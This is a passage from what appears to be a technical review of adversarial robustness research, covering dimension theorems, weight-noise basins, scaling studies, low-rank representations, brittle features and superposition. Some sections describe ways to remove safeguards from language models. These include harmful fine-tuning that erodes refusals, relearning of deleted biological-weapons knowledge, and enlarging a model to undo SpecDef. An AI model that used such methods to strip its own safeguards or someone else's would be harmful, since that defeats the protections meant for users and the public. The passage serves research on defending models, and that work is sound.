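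A second network in the same study shows how a decision that draws on many dimensions can be accurate but fragile. It computed a weighted sum of the squares of 500 coordinates and assigned a point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeded 1. It could classify every point correctly only if every weight lay between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, it made no errors on the 20 million test points, although 325 of its 500 weights were outside this range. Suppose half of the weights were 1.1 and the other half 0.5. A random point on the inner sphere would give a sum of about 0.8, which is correct, because the errors cancel. An attacker could instead choose a point on the inner sphere that is zero in every coordinate except those weighted 1.1. Its sum would be 1.1, so the network would wrongly assign it to the outer sphere. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on an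 unlimited supply of examples, every weight ended up in the correct range, so more data made the network robust without making it larger.

Robustness on the two spheres is therefore possible even in many dimensions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is near-perfect under attack. The method works because two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one.

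Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result for any classifier and any classes that are not too concentrated. For classes spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, take a class whose label the classifier gives to no more than half of the sphere. A random member of that class is either misclassified or within ε of a different label with probability at least

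1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

For ε = 0.1, this is 62% in 100 dimensions and 99.6% in 1,000. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes related results by Fawzi, Mahloujifar and their colleagues. When a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few regions of substantial size, most points lie close to a region with another label.

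*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the result for cubes and notes that the probability approaches 1 only if the density of the class stays bounded as the dimension d grows. A class of images that uses only the darker half of every pixel's range fills a fraction 2^(−d) of the cube of possible images, so its density is 2^d. At that density, the formula that Shafahi and colleagues give for Euclidean changes guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 0.33√d. The cube's diameter is √d, so the guarantee covers only changes of at least about a third of the diameter, in any number of dimensions.

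Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that vulnerability comes mainly from the data distribution rather than dimensionality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain real adversarial examples by itself.

In these theorems, d is the dimension of the space in which the attacker can move, not the number of directions a safeguard uses. For an attacker who adds small vectors to activations, d would be the number of entries in the activation vector, even if refusal depended on only one direction. The theorems don't show that a safeguard that uses many directions is weak, but they do mean we can't assume in general that more dimensions make a safeguard more robust.

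### Smoothness with respect to the weights

The closest analogue of the law for tampering would concern how much a model's behavior changes when its weights change. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this by adding Gaussian noise to every weight of several chat models. Performance stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level and then collapsed, a pattern they call a basin. At noise scales up to 0.001, Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect score on a test of refusing harmful requests. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a scale of 0.003 and to zero at 0.006.

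When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction instead of a random one, the smallest step they tested destroyed every ability. The direction in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights fell between these extremes. Steps along it quickly destroyed safety but left general knowledge, mathematics and coding intact.

They also derived a lower bound for models with noisy weights. Let S be the model's average score when every weight receives fresh noise of scale σ, and let D be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. After fine-tuning, the average score under the same noise is at least

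Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise makes the average score a smooth function of the weights, even if the original model's score is not smooth. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues estimated a safety score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. Starting from 0.9, the bound guarantees 0.61 after a move of 0.003 but only 0.02 after a move of 0.01.

Actual fine-tuning moves the weights outside the guaranteed region. Chen and colleagues give that region a radius of 0.01, but a fine-tuning run on harmful examples moved the weights by 0.071, and ordinary instruction tuning moved them by between 0.25 and 3.14. The guarantee also applies only to the model with noise added to its weights, and someone who has downloaded the model can run it without the noise.

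The harmful run stayed deep inside the basin when measured by total distance. Noise of scale 0.003 in all 7 billion weights moves them a total distance of about 251, some 3,500 times as far as the harmful run did. But random noise spreads over billions of directions and moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any particular one. The harmful run moved them about 24 times as far along its own direction. Tolerance of random changes is therefore weak evidence of tolerance of chosen ones, as it is for images.

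Larger models had wider basins. The basin of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter model, while the half-billion-parameter model barely had one. Chen and colleagues infer from the bound that larger models resist harmful fine-tuning better, but they did not test this by attacking models of different sizes. The bound depends on σ and not directly on the number of parameters, so a basin twice as wide doubles the guaranteed distance, which would still be well short of 0.071. They also suggest that having more parameters may make the worst direction more damaging, in which case larger models would be less resistant.

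They suggest that overparameterization may be one reason basins are easy to enlarge. They trained a 127-million-parameter model while adding noise to its weights at each step, and compared it with a normally trained one. When both were tested without noise, the noise-trained model had a slightly higher loss (a measure of prediction error), at 3.11 against 3.05. With noise of scale 0.035 added to the weights, its loss was only 3.52, while the normal model's was 7.41. After longer training followed by instruction tuning, the noise-trained model also lost somewhat less of its original ability to predict text.

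This supports the idea that training can make a model less sensitive to changes in its weights with little downside. The experiment used only one model size, so it does not show that spare parameters are the reason. It also measured forgetting during harmless fine-tuning, not the loss of refusal under attack.

Fine-tuning can be made harder by a sharply curved loss as well as by a flat basin. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecDef, which increases the curvature by enlarging a few singular values in selected weight matrices, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. Sharper curvature forces training to take smaller steps. In the standard bound for the fastest method that uses only gradients, the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so a 10,000-fold increase in curvature requires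 100 times as many steps.

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which developers had removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Without SpecDef, the model relearned the material in about 26 to 120 training steps, depending on the learning rate. When SpecDef multiplied the singular values by 10,000, every run at all five learning rates ruined the model instead. In a separate check, general test scores changed by at most about a point. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

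Rosati and colleagues then proved that slowing training in this way cannot stop an informed attacker. Under mild assumptions about the network, any such method must act through the weight matrices, and an attacker who understands it can restore fast training by making the model larger. The resources needed grow only linearly with model size. In a test on a small model, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about 4 times as many parameters, and undoing one of 10 million took about 10 times as many. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend these methods for protecting against accidental loss of safeguards, but not against determined attackers with large budgets.

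SpecDef also changes a model's resistance to fine-tuning without changing the number of dimensions a safeguard uses (its rank). It preserves the activations outside the layers it alters, so any safeguard encoded there keeps the same rank. Before SpecDef is applied, the model relearns dangerous material within 120 steps. Afterward, it breaks down under ordinary fine-tuning.

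## Measurements of size, rank and robustness

The law of robustness contains unknown constants and covers only models that fit noise, so it does not determine how large a practical model must be. Researchers have studied this by training models of different sizes and attacking them. A few have also varied the rank of a model's representations, which is a more direct test of the claim about dimensions.

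### Handwritten digits

In the best-known measurement, Mądry and colleagues started with a small network for MNIST digits, with two layers of 2 and 4 filters (small pattern detectors that scan the picture) followed by a layer of 64 neurons. They repeatedly doubled the width of every layer and trained the network at each size in three ways: on clean images, on images from a one-step attack, and on images from a stronger, multi-step attack. Every attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

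With ordinary training, wider networks resisted one-step attacks somewhat better. Training on the one-step attack gave no protection against the many-step attack at any width, because the networks learned to recognize only the narrow set of images the one-step attack produces. Training on the many-step attack worked, but only in networks that were wide enough. The smallest networks gave every image the same label, although they classified clean digits accurately after ordinary training.

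Bubeck and Sellke compared these results with their law. From the published chart, they read that robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at around 3 million. Their law says a smooth fit needs about nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the data. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and if digits vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, nd is roughly 1 to 10 million. They consider this estimate far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per training example.

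That verdict depends on which point on the chart counts as success. If that point is 3 million parameters, the law's prediction is within a factor of about 3, while the classical figure of 60,000 is 50 times too low. If it is 200,000 parameters, the law's prediction is 5 to 50 times too high and the classical figure is only about 3 times too low.

The jump may have little to do with smoothness. A network that gives all ten digits the same label scores about 10%, so the jump probably marks the width at which adversarial training starts to work. The law concerns which functions a network can represent, but small networks might fail because training cannot find a robust function they could represent.

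*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) contradicts Mądry and colleagues' conclusion about size. Widening a seven-layer network helped against attacks that follow the gradient, but the wider networks remained vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for damaging changes differently. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network was 94.0% accurate against an attack that used Carlini and Wagner's objective, so the disagreement may come from differences in training or in how the attacks were run.

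### The estimate for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs with roughly 200,000 numbers each. They guessed that its effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, and concluded that a good robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 100 million to 1 billion at the time. They suggested that the lack of robust models for ImageNet might simply be due to the networks being too small.

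The result depends mostly on the guess about dimension. One study that Bubeck and Sellke cite puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40, which makes nd about 560 million. Some robustly trained networks had already reached that size. Bubeck and Sellke give a reason for using a larger dimension, however. Under the isoperimetry condition, data confined to a small region behave as though they had more dimensions, so a sphere of radius r in d dimensions counts as having d/r² dimensions. With 40 dimensions and a radius of 0.2, the effective dimension would be 1,000.

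The noise level is also a guess, since nobody knows how much of an ImageNet label cannot be determined from the picture. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem measures changes to the input by Euclidean length, whereas the digit experiment limits the change to each pixel. They believe a version of the law holds for per-pixel changes but have not proved one.

Later work supports the direction of the prediction. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Singh, Croce and Hein found larger models to be more robust in a 2023 study of ImageNet training. But robustness could improve with size for many reasons, so this finding does not test whether there is a threshold at 10 billion parameters.

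### Scaling laws on small photographs

The digit experiment varied network size while keeping the data fixed. Bartoldson and colleagues varied both in 238 adversarial training runs on CIFAR10-style images, using networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make datasets of 5 million to 100 million images at seven levels of quality. They scored quality by how closely the statistics of the generated images matched those of real ones.

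They then fitted a formula for the loss on new pictures, which combines performance with and without an attack. In the notation used here, it is

L = A/p^α + B/n^β + E

The first term shrinks as the number of parameters p grows, and the second shrinks as the number of training images n grows. E is the loss that remains no matter how large p and n become. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs. Image quality affects both B and E. The fitted value of E was 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

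With good images, the best use of extra compute is to increase model size and data at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the compute, the model should be about 9 times as large and train on about 11 times as many images. With the worst images, a related fit suggests using the same increase in compute for a model about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images, because additional poor images help less.

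The previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it. It had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a 79-million-parameter model on more images and reached 71.59%. They also estimated that a model half the ideal size needs only about 10% more compute, if it trains on more data to compensate. Their best model, a larger network trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%, a record in 2024.

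The law of robustness cannot explain all the benefit of size in these runs. Some of the networks had far fewer parameters than training images; the smallest had 6 million parameters and trained on as many as 100 million images. Such networks are unlikely to memorize their labels, so the law probably does not apply to them. Larger networks were still more robust, presumably because they learned better general rules for telling the classes apart.

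The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues traced this limit partly to the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures their best model misclassified. The team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other pictures correctly. They judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original object or made the picture look like something else. Excluding those pictures raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

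Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing the remaining gap to human accuracy by scaling existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. They conclude that progress requires better algorithms and architectures.

### Language models of different sizes

Size alone is an unreliable defense for language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to each text.

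The effect of model size depended on the task. When Pythia models classified movie reviews as positive or negative, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to decide whether the first word of a text was longer than the second, size made no apparent difference.

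Each Qwen2.5 chat model resisted attacks on its refusals better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each example in it.

Their adversarial training experiments support this explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round used more.

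Howe and colleagues trained models against attack strings placed at the end of a text, and the resulting robustness did not fully carry over to strings placed elsewhere. When the string was 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it was at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate on spam detection after different amounts of adversarial training, for each Pythia model. Doubling the defender's compute always less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, each doubling by the defender would raise it by only about 41%. But the whole curve of attack compute against defense compute moved in the defender's favor as models grew. Extrapolating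 beyond the sizes they tested, Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

Larger models take more computation to attack partly because these attacks query the model repeatedly, and each query takes more computation on a larger model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) separates this effect from robustness in Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It concludes that the computation needed for an attack increases with model size, but the difficulty of jailbreaking the model does not necessarily increase as much.

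These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of parameter count. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, but training the larger ones took more compute. Qwen2.5's developers have not released its training data, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the data help explain why size made less difference in that family. Larger models generated much of the data, so the small Qwen2.5 models may have gained some of the larger models' robustness by training on it.

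Parameter count also doesn't measure the rank of a safeguard, since removing one direction suppressed refusal in both small and large chat models. Howe and colleagues changed only the input text, so their results can't be used to estimate how hard it is to remove a safeguard by editing weights or activations.

### Lower rank and higher robustness

Two studies of image classifiers changed rank directly, and both reported that lower rank improved robustness. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2018) added a training penalty that pushed a network's activations toward a small number of directions. At each step, a side branch reconstructed the activations using a matrix of limited rank, and the training loss included the reconstruction error. In the main experiment, the penalty applied to the 2,048 activations of the last layer before the output, with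 a target rank of 100. The training images were all clean.

The results on CIFAR10 looked spectacular. These are the robust accuracies of the larger network, a 50-layer ResNet, under 20-step attacks:

| Network and attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 20/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, attacked directly | 31.0% | 4.5% |
| Low-rank network, attacked directly | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| Low-rank network, given images made to fool the ordinary network | 56.8% | 20.6% |

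The last row shows that the direct attack was weak. Someone who can inspect the low-rank network can also use images made to fool another network, so the low-rank network's true robust accuracy at the larger budget is at most 20.6%. Direct attacks should normally do more damage than these borrowed images. When they do less, a likely cause is gradient masking, in which a defense hides the signal that an attack follows but leaves the weakness in place. Sanyal and colleagues included the borrowed images because they were concerned about gradient masking.

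A smaller, 18-layer network gave more believable results, since direct attacks did more damage than adversarial images borrowed from another network, as expected. Low rank still helped. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 26.7% to 31.3% with the low-rank penalty on one layer and to 37.6% with it on two. But accuracy was still falling as the attack took more steps, so these figures are only upper limits. For comparison, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same budget.

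It is also unclear whether low rank caused the improvement. Sanyal and colleagues built another version of the network with a narrow layer that limited the activations to the same low rank. Its measured robustness was much lower than that of the network trained with the penalty, and no higher than that of the ordinary network, sometimes lower. They suggest that the narrow layer blocked useful training signals early on, while the penalty did not.

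*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved robustness guarantees, which don't depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing. It used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label has a large enough lead, no change to the picture shorter than a certain length can alter the result. More noise allows a longer guaranteed length, but too much obscures the picture.

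Low rank eases this trade-off. In CIFAR10, each color channel has 1,024 pixels, but 200 directions capture most of the variation. Awasthi and colleagues projected every picture onto those directions before classifying it, which removes the noise in the other directions. Noise of scale σ has a typical length of σ√1,024 before projection and σ√200 after it. The classifier can therefore tolerate a σ about 2.3 times as large for the same length of noise.

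In one comparison, the new low-rank method and an earlier method both guaranteed correct labels for at least 35% of test images against any change of Euclidean length up to 1. The low-rank method was about 65% accurate on clean images, compared with about 50% for the earlier method. The earlier method did better against very small changes, because the low-rank method's projection discards a little useful detail.

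A different projection of the same rank also gave stronger guarantees against an attacker who can change every coordinate slightly. Awasthi and colleagues described each picture by the strengths of the wave patterns that compose it. A change of up to ε in each of the 3,072 coordinates can have a Euclidean length of 55.4ε. After projection, its length is at most 30.2ε, so the same Euclidean guarantee covers changes per coordinate that are about 1.8 times as large.

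These guarantees are good evidence that robustness to small input changes does not require a high-rank representation. Projection helps because an attacker gains nothing by changing the image in directions the classifier ignores. But an attacker with access to the model can tamper with it by removing the directions the classifier uses.

Sanyal and colleagues measured how concentrated the useful information was by training a simple linear classifier on the 50-layer network's activations for photographs in 20 classes. With all 2,048 dimensions, the classifier scored 78.1% for the low-rank network and 75.6% for the ordinary one. With only the five strongest directions, the scores were 72% and 48%. A network with so much of its information in five directions may resist small changes to a picture and still lose much of its accuracy if someone deletes those five, though neither study tested such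 an attack.

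## Experiments on robust features, brittle features and crowded representations

Measurements of size and rank can show whether robustness changes, but not why ordinary classifiers are brittle. One explanation is that some easily altered patterns do predict the label, so networks learn to rely on them during training. A rival explanation is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, and attackers exploit the overlaps. The two explanations differ on whether more dimensions would help.

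### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

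average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images and stops doing so under attack.

Suppose each image yields a coarse measurement and a fine one. The coarse measurement averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The fine one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class. After scaling each measurement to unit variance across both classes, the coarse one is 0.71-useful and the fine one is 0.89-useful. An attacker who can move an image by a distance of 0.2 lowers these values to 0.57 and −0.89, so the fine measurement then indicates the wrong class on average.

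Ordinary training doesn't penalize a classifier for using the fine measurement. If the noise in the two measurements is Gaussian and independent, the best classifier that uses both is right 98.7% of the time, while one that uses only the coarse measurement is right 84.1% of the time. Under attack, the first is right about 9% of the time and the second about 79%. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a general version of this case, with Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions, and showed that adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to directions like the fine one, even though these directions help on clean data.

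### Training sets that isolate one kind of feature

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new versions of the CIFAR10 training set. They first trained a 50-layer ResNet adversarially. For each training image, such as a frog, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the frog. They then labeled the adjusted image "frog". Because they picked the starting image at random, what remained of it carried no information about the label. The new training set therefore contained mainly the features the robust network used.

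As a control, they built a second set in the same way, but matched the activations of an ordinarily trained network. They then trained a new network on each set without any attacks and tested it on the original test images. Budgets here are the Euclidean length of the change:

| Training set and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
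| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images matched to the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images matched to the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. Longer attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered this accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

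Another experiment tested whether brittle features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image by a length of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it with that class. To a person, the training set would look mislabeled, with pictures of dogs called "cat". A network trained on it still scored 63.3% on ordinary test images with their correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

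Changing a picture so that a network classifies it as a cat might add a little robust information about cats, which could explain some of this score. Ilyas and colleagues therefore built a version in which each picture's new label was the class after its original one in the list. Robust features were then consistently paired with the wrong label, yet the network still scored 43.7%. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

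These scores are strong evidence that some brittleness comes from patterns that predict the label. If the small changes had contained only quirks of the network under attack, a new network could not have learned from them to classify ordinary photographs. The experiments don't show that all brittleness has this source.

### Attacks that carry no features

Preetum Nakkiran showed in a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues that some adversarial examples do not rely on useful features. He constructed examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When labels were assigned at random, training on these examples gave 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 62.0% for standard adversarial examples. When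 labels were assigned by a fixed rule, the figures were 7.8% and 33.4%. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but reply that useful non-robust features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages models from using them.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common adversarial examples that carry no features are, calling them "adversarial bugs". They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. An attack that changes a real feature of the data should also affect these networks, while one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network should barely move their outputs. Crawford and colleagues scored each successful attack by how far the four networks' average output moved, as a fraction of the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. They made no sharp division between bugs and features,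 but a score below 0.1 means that the average output barely moved.

Attacks that changed pixels only slightly relied heavily on bugs. When each pixel could change by 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR10 network scored below 0.1. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share was 36.6% at 8/255 and did not fall to 3.5% until 32/255. Adversarial training therefore made both bugs and features harder to exploit.

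Sharpness-aware minimization, another training method, affected only the bugs. It trains a network toward weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At 1/255, it reduced the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But manipulating real features took a change with an average length of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network. Making a model tolerate small weight changes thus does not necessarily make its features robust to changes in the input.

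A bug that works on only one network might still matter if that network is an open-weight language model. Everyone who downloads the model has the same weights, so an attack found on one copy works on all of them.

### Whether brittle features are real features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are generally useful. They trained networks on robust and non-robust image sets in four ways: one with labels, and three without, in which the networks matched altered copies of the same image, filled in hidden patches or removed noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones.

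Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This narrows the sense in which the features are "useful", but the explanation of brittleness mostly still holds, because a classifier trained on labels will still learn whatever features predict the labels. Language models might learn brittle shortcuts mainly during refusal training, because it resembles classification more than learning to predict text does, although Li and colleagues did not study this.

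They also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust images held up poorly against stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues found the same. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, a network trained on such images had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to make the images. This budget allows a change of length up to 1.74, more than three times the largest budget in the table above. The gap was already wide at 3/255, where the scores were 42.2% and 83.2%.

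Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 changed real features, so bugs don't seem to explain the gap. Crawford and colleagues then repeated the image-matching procedure with the network trained on the robust images. The resulting images looked much more like the non-robust set than the robust one. The network had apparently learned brittle features from images made to contain only robust ones.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that robust and brittle features are hard to separate because many brittle features respond to small parts of larger, meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. To test this, they trained networks on relabeled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues and tested them on images matched to robust networks. If brittle features were separate artifacts in the data, they should not help on these test images.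 With random relabeling, the networks scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR10, where guessing gives 10%. With a fixed relabeling rule, which penalizes any use of robust features, they scored only 11% to 14%. The same rule on nine ImageNet classes gave 22% to 24%, where guessing gives 11%. The overlap seems to be real but accounts for only part of what brittle features can do.

This suggests that choosing better training examples may not be enough to make a safeguard robust. A model could still learn to recognize harmful requests by small, easily altered parts, unless its training also includes requests with those parts changed.

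### Features that share dimensions

The rival account attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions. A plane has at most two perpendicular directions, so a network that stores three features there must let some of them overlap. This works well if most features are inactive most of the time, because overlapping features then seldom interfere.

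Suppose feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length one. The network's activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation. To read feature j, a later layer measures the component along vⱼ:

reading of j = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ · cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to one feature's reading. If the directions of two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, an activation of 2 on one adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the reading of the other. A later layer that treats readings above 0.5 as a sign of the second feature would then detect it when it is absent.

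An attacker can also combine many small overlaps between features. Suppose M features are spread as evenly as possible over d dimensions. The squared cosines between one feature and all M features, itself included, then add up to M/d. If the attacker can change the M activations by a vector of length ε, they can shift the reading of any one feature by up to ε√(M/d). This limit is ε for 20 features in 20 dimensions and about 2.2ε for 100 features in the same 20 dimensions. In this idealized case, vulnerability depends on the number of features per dimension, so adding dimensions helps only if the number of features does not grow as fast.

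*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports this pattern in small networks that compress and then reconstruct a list of features. Their vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The study does not establish how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended these experiments with 30 networks that each compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units. The networks differed in how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time, because networks pack features more tightly when the features are rarer. Gorton and Lewis then attacked each network with changes whose length was 10% of a typical input's. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for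 a dip where the networks stored features as opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, which somewhat confounds the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the more crowded networks look less vulnerable. They also trained networks adversarially on the same data, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

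Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they studied 18-layer ResNets that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They rebuilt the classifiers' activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct an activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. With 8, 16 or 32 active features, the rebuilt activations were more accurate for the more robust classifiers. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer stored features are easier to describe.

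The brittle-feature account predicts the same result. If adversarial training makes a network discard brittle features, the network has fewer features to store, so crowding falls. Less superposition would then be a side effect of robustness and not its cause.

In a further test, a multi-step attack increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack increased it only to 128. This is consistent with strong attacks working by activating many overlapping features. But an attack could activate many features for other reasons, and the test does not show that the extra features caused the errors.

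### Robustness at different widths

The most direct test of crowding comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks on lists of numbers in which each number was evidence for one class, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. This made it possible to check whether an attack had changed the right answer as well as the network's. A narrow middle layer forced the classes to share dimensions. These are the robust accuracies for attacks with a budget of 0.2:

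| Width of the middle layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy fell steeply as classes became more crowded. When there was more than one class per dimension, the wider layer had higher robust accuracy at the same level of crowding. Stevinson and colleagues also used the overlaps between classes to predict the most damaging change, and the changes that the attack found closely matched it, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

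Rank alone did not determine the attack. Stevinson and colleagues give two examples of three classes in a plane that have the same rank but differ in the direction of the third class. The best attack from the first class to the second leaves the evidence for the third class unchanged in one example but changes it strongly in the other.

The results for image classifiers were less favorable to the theory. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on the ten classes of CIFAR10, with a layer of 2 to 10 dimensions inserted before the output. With 2 dimensions, the average overlap between class directions was 0.61, and the overlaps predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the average overlap was 0.12 and the correlation fell to 0.16.

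But the extra dimensions did little to stop the attacks. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with 2 dimensions and 13.8% with 10. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come from reduced capacity. The figures also show that reducing overlap in this layer did not make the classifier robust. The attacks may have used another weakness, perhaps in an earlier layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

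These experiments seem to conflict with the guarantees that Awasthi and colleagues improved by lowering rank. However, Awasthi and colleagues' projection discarded weak patterns along with the dimensions that carried them, while Stevinson and colleagues packed the same number of classes into fewer dimensions.

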